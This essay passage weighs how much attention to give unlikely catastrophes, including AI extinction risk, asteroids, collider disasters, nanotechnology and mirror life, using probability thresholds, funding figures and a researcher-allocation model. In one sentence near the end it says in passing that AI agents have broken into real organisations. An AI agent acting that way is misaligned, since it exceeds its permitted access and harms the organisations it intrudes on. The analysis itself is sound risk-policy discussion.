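The novelist Cory Doctorow makes the charge explicitly in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), written after a public discussion with Bengio in Montreal. He asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, the world has spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a god, and if another few trillion don't produce one, enthusiasts can always ask for more. That is a good question for investors, but Bengio wants to guard against dangerous AI. If trillions more dollars brought no further progress, people like him would have a reason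 to worry less, whereas Pascal's believer gets no such evidence in this life.

The usual reply to Cegłowski is that people who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay from the newsletter Thing of Things, describes asking people who work in AI safety for the chance that humanity will go extinct within ten years. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and nobody said 1 in a sextillion. The essay's own guess is perhaps 1%, about the proportion of Americans in prison. Yudkowsky, who invented the mugging to illustrate what he considered a mistake, has also said that people shouldn't defend work on existential risk by appealing to small chances of large effects.

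A commenter replied that the essay had the wrong probability in mind. The tiny probability is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, and a high risk of extinction makes it even smaller. If every century brought a 10% chance of extinction, humanity would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 100 centuries. A defender could say that the danger will fall once people learn to control AI, but that assumption also needs support. Cegłowski's charge therefore succeeds against the argument from oceans of tears, but not against someone who simply wants to protect the people alive today.

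The chance that any one person's work makes the difference may also be tiny. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares this to voting, which we don't consider a mugging even though a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Suppose 10,000 researchers together reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. Each one's share of the reduction is 1 in a million, which is still worth 8,000 lives in expectation. This isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, because the group has a reasonable chance of success.

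### Where the reply stops working

There must be some probability below which this defence fails. The Thing of Things essay says that people can reason about chances of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000, but confuse themselves at around 1 in a billion. We can narrow this down by asking when a programme would be worth its price if we counted only people now alive. Take the programme from the previous section, which cost $10 billion and halved the chance of catastrophe. American regulators will typically accept a cost of about $10 million to prevent one death, so the programme would need to save 1,000 lives on average. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion of us, it does so when the chance is at least 1 in 4 million:

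½ × 1/4,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 1,000

(The earlier threshold was 1 in 5,000 because it counted only $100 trillion of damage, or $12,500 per person.)

If the probability is below about 1 in 4 million, defenders of this programme would have to count people who may never exist, and so would be relying on a small chance of a vast benefit after all. A cheaper programme could be justified at a lower probability, and a less effective one would need a higher probability. The superforecasters' estimate is about 15,000 times this threshold, while Ng's 1 in 10 million is below it. If Ng's estimate is right, so is Cegłowski's criticism of the argument, at least for a programme of this size.

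Someone unsure whom to believe might give the superforecasters a 1% chance of being right and Ng 99%. The combined probability would be about 1 in 26,000, still well above the line. This reasoning is uncomfortably like the mugger's trick of asking whether you are really sure he is lying. It is legitimate only if there is some evidence for the higher figure, such as the behaviour of existing AI systems. The argument for funding a defence against aliens fails for the additional reason that nobody knows of a programme that would halve the danger.

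### How low should the bar be?

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that critics usually set the bar for attention too high. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. His main target is an editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the editors would have needed to be almost certain that the worriers were wrong, and that they couldn't have had the expertise for that. He doesn't claim to know that the worriers are right.

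Price compares this to an emergency room, where doctors examine many healthy people because missing one heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. He also cites the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Managers overruled them, the seals failed and seven people died.

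Price uses airline safety to get a rough idea of an acceptable risk from AI. About 100,000 commercial flights take off each day, and he assumes three serious accidents a year, which gives roughly 1 accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper limit for a technology that could wipe out our species. Ng's estimate of the risk from AI is also 1 in 10 million, but it is per century, and it isn't clear what would count as a flight for AI. If each new AI system counted as a flight and companies released 100 a year, Price's limit would allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per century.

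The principle also has no natural lower limit on probability. An airliner might carry 150 people. If we lowered the threshold in proportion to the number of lives at risk, a danger to all 8 billion of us would deserve attention at a probability of about 1 in 500 trillion. Nearly any danger would qualify, including an alien invasion. Price recognises this as Pascal's mugging and calls it a reasonable objection. He answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

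This answer is sensible, but it means that high stakes alone aren't enough. The *Challenger* engineers deserved a hearing because they could name the part that would fail and explain why, whereas the mugger offers only his word. Drastic measures should also require a stronger case, as the ban on advanced AI did in the previous section. A hospital can reasonably give everyone with chest pain a blood test, but not open-heart surgery.

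## How have scientists and governments treated other remote dangers?

Governments pay astronomers to check every asteroid they can find, and have agreed in advance which results would justify doing more. Scientists have handled the possible dangers of particle colliders, molecular nanotechnology and mirror life less formally, but in each case somebody had to decide how seriously to take a catastrophe that had never happened.

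### The search for asteroids

At the start of this century astronomers knew of about 1,000 asteroids whose orbits pass near Earth's. By September 2026 they knew of more than 42,000, according to Fraza's *Біля Землі виявили понад 40 тисяч астероїдів*, a Ukrainian news report based on European Space Agency figures. A Bulgarian report, *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди*, says astronomers have catalogued more than 880 of the estimated 934 that are over a kilometre wide, but fewer than half of those over 140 metres, which could devastate a region.

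Congress has told NASA to find more than 90% of this second group. NASA JPL's *NEO Surveyor* describes an infrared space telescope that should find at least two-thirds of them in five years. The telescope will launch in September 2027, or June 2028 at the latest, according to The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*. It will also spot asteroids that the Sun's glare hides from observers on the ground. One such asteroid, about 20 metres wide, exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people.

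Two international groups decide what to do about a threatening asteroid. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that might try to deflect it. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* gives the thresholds that its members accepted in 2017:

| Action | Chance of impact | Width of asteroid | Time until impact |
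|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | over 1% | over 10 metres | any |
| Prepare people on the ground | over 10% | over 20 metres | within 20 years |
| Start planning a space mission | over 1% | over 50 metres | within 50 years |

The 1% threshold for warnings is a compromise between alarming people too often and telling them too late. SMPAG also wanted a figure that the public and governments could understand. Officials on the ground can't do much until they know roughly where the asteroid would land, so their threshold is higher. Planning for a space mission starts at a lower probability because the mission may need decades of notice.

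These thresholds take little account of how bad the impact would be. Suppose an asteroid 10 kilometres wide had a 0.5% chance of hitting Earth in 30 years and would kill everyone. The expected loss would be about 40 million people, yet the asteroid would fall below all three thresholds. An asteroid 50 metres wide with a slightly higher chance of impact could qualify for a mission. Governments would surely make an exception for the larger one, since the thresholds are only recommendations. But under Price's principle that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, the probability needed to trigger action would fall as the potential damage rose.

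### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The system's first real test was an asteroid that a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed closest to Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) describes what happened next. The first calculations put the chance of it hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 at about 0.05%. Such estimates usually fall within days, but this one kept rising. It exceeded 1% in late January, and on 29 January IAWN issued its first warning outside an exercise. The United Nations forwarded the warning to member states the next day.

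The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Five days later it was 0.004%, or about 1 in 26,000, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as an expected pattern. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide. Earth takes up 1% of the line, so the chance of impact is about 1%. If better measurements rule out two-thirds of the line but not the part with Earth on it, the chance rises to 3%. If the next measurement rules out that part too, the chance drops almost to zero.

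The drop doesn't make the warning a mistake. If astronomers' estimates are accurate, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss.

By early February the asteroid had met the threshold for planning a space mission, because astronomers thought it was about 60 metres wide. SMPAG met on 5 February, decided it was too soon to recommend a mission, and planned to look again around the end of April, when the asteroid would be fading from view. This was sensible, since a few more weeks of observation would take little effort and would probably settle whether the asteroid would hit Earth. But if the estimated chance of impact had still been above 1% when the asteroid faded, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 to see it again. NASA engineers later calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached it in early 2027, but Brent Barbee, who led the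 analysis, said nobody could yet prepare such a mission so quickly.

Deflection itself has worked once. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by 32 minutes. The astronomer David Jewitt has pointed out that an asteroid ten times as big would need 1,000 such spacecraft for the same small nudge. (Ten times the width means about 1,000 times the mass.)

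The asteroid 2024 YR4 could have destroyed a city, but it was far too small to threaten civilisation. Much of the warning system for extinction-level asteroids is therefore tested on smaller ones, which probably also account for much of its political support.

### The colliders and the flawed argument

Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, have raised fears of disasters that nobody can practise on in small versions. Before and after the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva in 2008, people worried that a collision might destroy the Earth in one of three ways. It might create a black hole. It might produce a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might tip empty space into a lower energy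 state, which would spread at the speed of light and make life impossible.

Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions, many of them much more violent, for billions of years, and that such collisions must be safe because the Moon and the stars are still there. But a strangelet created by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would usually fly off at great speed, while one created by two beams meeting head-on might be left nearly at rest. An influential study therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Dangerous strangelets from these collisions would eventually drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. The study put the risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion per year.

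Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what such a number means. It gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument might not be. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the safety report. The second half of the formula adds the risk that remains if the argument is flawed. Suppose a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹). We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that if so, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster:

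P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so a new calculation that used the same argument and gave 1 in a trillion would barely lower the risk.

Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even if each of the roughly 30 steps in the RHIC study had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Physicists can also be badly wrong when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

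After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety case. Our survival is poor evidence of safety, because even if most planets were destroyed, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one that hadn't been. They repaired the argument with a model of when planets form, and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

So the experts had missed something important, which the formula allows for, but correcting it revealed no danger. This is one reason to question the last number in the formula, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 for illustration and admit that people have very little idea what it should be. If it were 1 in a billion, the possible flaw would add almost nothing to the risk. They reply that such a low number needs its own argument. Suppose we would accept 1,000 expected deaths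 from running the LHC, and its safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it bold to assume this without saying why.

One objection is that the formula seems to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that any action is perfectly safe. They answer that a falling pencil has no plausible way to end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. This is a good answer, but it means the formula is useful only after someone has described how the disaster could happen. The formula also applies to every reassuring number in this subject, including Ng's 1 in 10 million for AI and the similar figure for expanding aliens.

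Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's safety study of black holes at the LHC guarded against a flaw in any one argument by giving three, with each later argument covering the case where the earlier ones fail. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should at least keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, either they would grow too slowly to consume the Earth in its natural lifetime, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. In the example above, a second argument with its own 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would cut the extra risk from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, provided the two were independent. Arguments about the same physics are never completely independent,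 but a second one still reduces the risk.

Giddings and Mangano stated their conclusion without giving a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. He may be right about the physics, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small. Ord and colleagues wanted a further review that included people from outside physics. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, switched the machine on in 2008.

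### Nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology, also known as atomically precise manufacturing, would build large objects from very small parts, with every atom in its intended place. People feared that it would make powerful weapons cheap to produce in bulk, or that tiny self-replicating machines would get out of control. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate was a 5% chance that nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, the same as for superintelligent AI.

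The two subjects have since had very different histories. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, investigated the risks of atomically precise manufacturing and found little consensus about whether the technology was feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when. It called its report, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a shallow investigation. Nearly a decade later, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) described the technology as still at an early stage and criticized much of the literature as old and speculative. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, 80,000 Hours says the risks might still be significant, but that the small amount of investment makes the problem less urgent.

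Nobody has proved that molecular nanotechnology is impossible or that it would be safe. Interest seems to have fallen mainly because the technology was making little progress and few people were funding it. If a company announced a working molecular factory, the old worries would immediately deserve another look.

In a 2008 survey, people who had thought about catastrophes gave nanotechnology a 5% chance of ending humanity, and within a few years most of the field had moved on. Sceptics about AI can fairly cite this as a reason to distrust such estimates, including the identical one for AI. But it is also a problem for the parity argument, because two dangers that look equally plausible at one time can soon need very different treatment. In 2008 someone could have used the survey to argue that AI was no more plausible a danger than nanotechnology. That would have been a bad guide to dividing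 attention over the next 18 years, because AI advanced enormously and nanotechnology hardly did.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, but chemists have made some mirror-image molecules, and a few biologists had hoped to build a whole mirror cell.

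In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), came with a long technical report on how someone might make the bacteria and what harm they could do. Two of the scientists restated the case in Think Global Health. The 38 included two Nobel laureates and some researchers who had spent years working towards the technology. They thought mirror bacteria could be built within 10 to 30 years.

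They start from the fact that living things recognise each other partly by the shapes of their molecules. Our immune system evolved to detect and break down ordinary bacteria, and many of its tools would fit a mirror bacterium about as well as a left glove fits a right hand. The defences of other animals and plants would have the same problem, as would many of the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium would struggle to digest much of our food, but it could live on nutrients that have no left or right form. It wouldn't need to produce any poison to cause harm. James Smith, who directs a fund set up to discuss the problem, told 80,000 Hours that "all a mirror bacterium needs to be able to do is grow."

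This account is much more specific than any given for an alien invasion, and other scientists can check parts of it without building the organism. For example, they can make single mirror molecules and see how immune cells respond. The weakest part of the account is probably the claim that a mirror bacterium would grow, since it would have to compete with ordinary bacteria that are far better suited to the available food. The severity is also uncertain, because an infection that is dangerous to a patient might not spread worldwide.

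The warning about mirror life was unusually credible because the scientists who gave it had little to gain by declaring part of their own field too dangerous to continue. The company heads who signed the Statement on AI Risk, by comparison, had a possible commercial motive. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

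The response to mirror life so far has mostly been discussion. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists meetings planned for 2025, including in Britain and Singapore, where other scientists would scrutinise the findings and consider how to prevent the risks. In October 2025, *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) commented on a workshop about biosafety and biosecurity. The field is still tiny, and Smith thought someone could become their country's leading policy expert on mirror life within a few weeks or months.

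He also mentioned estimates that making mirror life would cost about another $500 million to $1 billion. That is more than a rogue scientist could raise, but less than many governments and companies spend on a single project. The high cost gives people who want to prevent mirror life some time, and means they have fairly few funders to persuade.

### What official assessments include

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess the worst dangers of the next 30 years. The law covers both extinction and anything "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, as Pielke (2024) explains in *Global Existential Risks*. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, produced the assessment, which examined AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.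 RAND found that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade, though not because of supervolcanoes or impacts from space.

The legal definitions concern only how bad an outcome would be. An alien invasion or a strangelet that consumed the planet would easily meet them, but neither is on RAND's list, so in practice the assessors needed more than severity. Five of their six dangers have happened before in some form or come from weapons that already exist, and AI is the exception. These lists can also go out of date quickly. RAND's report came out a few weeks before the warning about mirror life, so it couldn't have listed that danger by name.

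Britain's National Risk Register scores each danger by the likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst case, looking two years ahead for attacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. These periods suit floods and power cuts, but a catastrophe that might arrive in the 2040s could score close to zero until it was too late to prepare. The government treats slower dangers, including AI, separately as "chronic risks".

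Listing a danger doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that no government yet makes a systematic effort to understand these dangers as a whole.

### From a story to a budget

People described each of these dangers in enough detail for others to look for mistakes. Astronomers could publish an orbit, physicists could ask what cosmic rays had already done, and the mirror-life scientists could name the parts of the immune system that might fail. Omaar was therefore right to ask how AI would cause a catastrophe.

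An agreed probability mattered less. Only the asteroid thresholds depend on one, and they work because astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact. The collider reviews, the warning about mirror life and the replacement of encryption that a quantum computer could break all went ahead without one. Price makes a similar point about *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. He argues that people who manage risks often have to work with rough and disputed judgements.

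The first response usually cost little. A 3% chance of losing a city to an asteroid led to more telescope time and some meetings, and fears about colliders led to a few papers. People spent more, or asked others to give something up, only when the evidence supported it or the sacrifice was small. The mirror-life scientists asked for a whole line of research to stop, but hardly anyone was doing that research and no industry depended on it.

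These cases don't prove that the attention was well judged. All four dangers were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the years in question, so we can learn little from the absence of one. The cases also include only dangers that somebody noticed. But they suggest that timing matters as much as probability. It was easy to ask biologists not to build a bacterium that none of them had built, but harder to question the LHC when it was nearly ready to run, and CERN did not wait for the extra review. AI companies already have customers, investors and rivals, so asking them to stop is much harder now than in 2008, when respondents to the Oxford survey rated AI and nanotechnology equally.

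## How should attention be divided among dangers of unequal weight?

Even if AI and nanotechnology had been equally likely to end humanity, as the people surveyed at Oxford in 2008 thought, they wouldn't necessarily have deserved equal attention, because at least four other things matter.

Scale is how much we would lose. Tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort would reduce a danger, so a town would build a levee before a meteorite defence. Neglectedness is how little effort a danger already receives. It matters because the first inspector of a bridge will probably find more cracks than the twentieth. Lead time is how long a remedy takes compared with how long we have. A town that expects a flood in 50 years can usually wait, but not if the dam it needs would take 45 years to build.

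### Splitting 100 researchers

We can combine most of these into a simple rule. Suppose that each doubling of the number of researchers removes the same share of a danger, so that going from 1 researcher to 2 helps as much as going from 50 to 100. Economists call this logarithmic returns. It is a reasonable first guess when people do the most useful work first. The weight of a danger is then

w = probability × loss × tractability

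where tractability is the share of the danger that each doubling removes. If we measure the loss in lives, w is the number of lives we expect each doubling to save. With x researchers, the total is w × log₂(x), where log₂(x) is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to x.

For a danger with weight w and x researchers, one more researcher adds a benefit proportional to w/x. Suppose two dangers have 50 researchers each, and one has three times the weight of the other. Moving one researcher to the heavier danger gains about three times as much as it loses. Further moves help until w/x is the same for both, which happens with 75 researchers on the heavier danger and 25 on the lighter one. With any number of dangers, the best split of a fixed budget is in proportion to their weights.

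The table applies this to 100 researchers. All the inputs are invented, and they cover the next hundred years.

| Danger | Chance | Loss (lives) | Share removed per doubling | Weight | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.5% | 8 billion | 1% | 400,000 | 80 |
| Quantum codebreaking | 40% | 1 million | 20% | 80,000 | 16 |
| Personality editing | 0.05% | 8 billion | 0.5% | 20,000 | 4 |
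| Alien contact | 0.001% | 8 billion | 0.1% | 80 | 0.016 |

Some of the inputs are based on figures in earlier sections. The chance for AI is close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Caplan's 5% chance of a lasting world tyranny within a thousand years is about 0.5% per century, and the chance for personality editing is a tenth of that. A permanent tyranny is treated as equivalent to losing everyone. The loss from codebreaking is $10 trillion of damage, converted to lives at $10 million each. The chance for aliens is 100 times the earlier estimate for expanding civilisations, in case the model behind that estimate is wrong.

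In this example, codebreaking is 80 times as likely as an AI catastrophe and 20 times as tractable, but it gets a fifth as many researchers because the loss would be 8,000 times smaller.

The rule counts everyone working on a danger, including those already there. If 50 people already worked on codebreaking, adding 100 newcomers would make 150 researchers. Codebreaking should have 24 of them, so no newcomers should join it. About 95 newcomers should work on AI and 5 on personality editing.

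Logarithmic returns can't be exactly right and are best treated as a rough guide. They imply that enough doublings of effort would remove more than the whole danger, and they don't fit projects like a dam, which is useless until finished. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the rule also assigns someone to every danger, however implausible.

### A sceptic's inputs

A sceptic would object to the first row of the table. If she thinks humanity would recover from most AI disasters and cuts the loss to 800 million lives, AI's weight falls by 90% and its share drops from 80 researchers to 29. The result is the same if she instead agrees with Ng's 2015 view that there is little useful work to do, and cuts the tractability to a tenth. But if she adopts Ng's later probability estimate of 1 in 10 million, AI gets 0.008 researchers, or about 14 hours of work a year, while codebreaking gets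 80 researchers and personality editing 20.

The probability affects the result most. A tenfold change in any of the formula's three inputs has the same effect, but the two probabilities here differ by a factor of 50,000, and people seldom disagree about scale or tractability by nearly that much.

With Ng's figure, aliens get ten times as much attention as AI, but only because the alien estimate includes a hundredfold allowance for error and Ng's doesn't. If we give his estimate the same allowance, both dangers have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. They are equally plausible and equally bad, as in the parity argument, yet AI gets 0.8 researchers and aliens get 0.08, because the work on AI is ten times as tractable.

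Using the sceptic's split when the original inputs were right would lose about 2.3 million lives in expectation, compared with a starting point of one researcher per danger. The opposite mistake would lose about 230,000, mostly because too few people would be working on codebreaking. If the sceptic had to pick one of the two splits, she should therefore pick the original unless she thought its inputs had less than about a 9% chance of being right. A compromise would be better than either. This reasoning is safe only with ordinary levels of doubt, since at tiny probabilities it turns into Pascal's mugging.

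### Keeping watch

In the original example, alien contact gets 0.016 of a researcher's time, or about 27 hours a year. That is enough to read some papers but not to run a telescope. Rounding it down to zero would leave nobody to notice if the danger became more serious.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a signal that multiplies the weight of alien contact by 1,000, making it equal to codebreaking. If someone is listening when the signal arrives, we can move about 14 of the 100 researchers onto the problem, which saves roughly 200,000 lives in expectation. Because the chance of a signal is only 1 in 1,000, keeping watch saves about 200 lives in expectation. Taking a researcher off AI to keep watch loses about 7,000, so with only 100 researchers a full-time watcher is a mistake. With 10,000 researchers, moving one loses only about 70 lives, and the watch saves about 700 because more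 people are available to respond. A very small share for monitoring can therefore be right even for the least likely danger.

Watching for a danger is more useful when people have agreed how to respond to what they see, as they have with asteroids. It is useless against anything that arrives without warning. *SETI Institute Launches Lab to Study Human Dimensions of Finding Life* (Clarence Oxford, 2026) describes preparation on about the right scale. The lab started in April with two directors and a first group of fellows that includes a historian and a specialist in science communication. They will study how to announce an uncertain discovery, how to deal with misinformation about it, and what to learn from past false alarms.

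### Work that comes too early

Watching a danger is different from trying to solve it, which people can start doing too soon. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Littman did not object to raising awareness or exploring the possibilities. Yampolskiy replies that AI systems already exist, and that waiting for the danger to appear is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is on fire.

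Either of them could be right, depending on how far away the danger is. Suppose half of all safety work becomes useless every five years because the technology has changed. Work done five years early keeps half its value, 20 years early a sixteenth, and a century early less than a millionth. If dangerous AI had been hundreds of years away in 2015, as Ng expected, nearly all technical work on it would have been wasted. If it was 15 years away, an eighth of the value would have survived. Some early work, such as training people who can teach others, keeps its value longer.

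A good test of whether work on a danger can wait is whether people who started later, knowing more, would still finish in time. For encryption, we can answer this using Mosca's inequality. Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, so the test has to allow for it arriving early.

### What people actually spend

As of 1 November 2026, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) listed 13 philanthropic funders of AI safety. Their giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks, and some of that money may not go to AI.

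The list leaves out most government money, which overtook philanthropy in about 2023, according to the forum post *A genealogy of AI safety*. Money alone is also a poor measure of attention. The post finds a large mismatch between funding and scientific attention, with interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, getting about 37 times as much attention from scientists as its grants would predict.

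The search for aliens gets far less. NASA awarded 11 grants to look for signs of alien technology between 1994 and 2024, according to *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026), totaling $4.2 million, or 0.0007% of the agency's funding after adjusting for inflation. Supercluster's *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* describes a privately funded ten-year search that cost $100 million.

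That happens to match the budget that *Relative Likelihood of Success* (2018) justified by comparing the chance of finding intelligent aliens with the chance of finding simple life such as microbes. According to the paper, the justified budget would drop steeply if life rarely becomes intelligent or if civilisations don't last long.

The AI safety funders gave about 57 times as much in 2025 as Breakthrough Listen spent in an average year. In the invented example, AI gets 5,000 times as many researchers as aliens, so by that standard the search for aliens already gets more than its share. But most people who search for aliens want to find them rather than defend us from them, and curiosity is a good reason to fund that work.

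Ridicule has also affected funding for the search for alien life. In 1992 NASA was about to begin a ten-year search with roughly 0.1% of its $15 billion budget. Veggeberg reports in *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* that congressional staff blamed the programme's political troubles on a "giggle factor". Congress cancelled the programme the next year. That may have been the right decision, but a subject's sounding funny is not evidence that it matters less.

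Money goes both to building quantum technology and to guarding against it. The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 authorised about $1.2 billion over five years for American research. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving priority federal systems to post-quantum encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That is more per year than the 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025, for a danger that probably couldn't end civilisation. The spending may still be justified, because the remedy is known and much of the money pays for installing it.

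Spending on building AI is much larger than spending on AI safety. The $1.4 trillion that Doctorow counted is about 750 times what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, points out that investors aren't pouring tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses. The spending on building AI doesn't prove that AI is dangerous, but if it is, the spending leaves less time to prepare.

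### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics of the Statement on AI Risk were more concerned about the harm AI was already doing than about aliens or codebreaking. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day as the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that most of the signatories probably thought runaway AI would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee. They argued that people could start reducing AI's present harms immediately, and that the institutions built to do this would also help with later dangers.

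This argument about tractability and lead time was good in 2023. It is weaker now that AI agents have broken into real organisations, because work to stop them reduces present harm and might also help contain a more capable system later.

Others claimed that talking about extinction was itself harmful. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticises called it "fearmongering" and not constructive. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policy makers from more immediate problems, though it also thought catastrophe couldn't be ruled out.

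Researchers can test whether one worry displaces another. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

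Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose rather than fell, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second rise could easily be due to chance.

The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe.

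The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about budgets. A survey respondent can give every harm a ten, but a minister with one team of officials has to choose what they work on. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying that in general one should assume such claims of distraction are false. That is too strong for decisions about money and officials' time, which the experiments didn't measure.

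Governments and donors gave mixed evidence in 2023 on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's other harms. President Biden's executive order in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But at the British government's AI safety summit that month, three of the four discussions about risk were on subjects related to extinction, and the fourth was about democracy, rights and fairness. We don't know what any of these governments and donors would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

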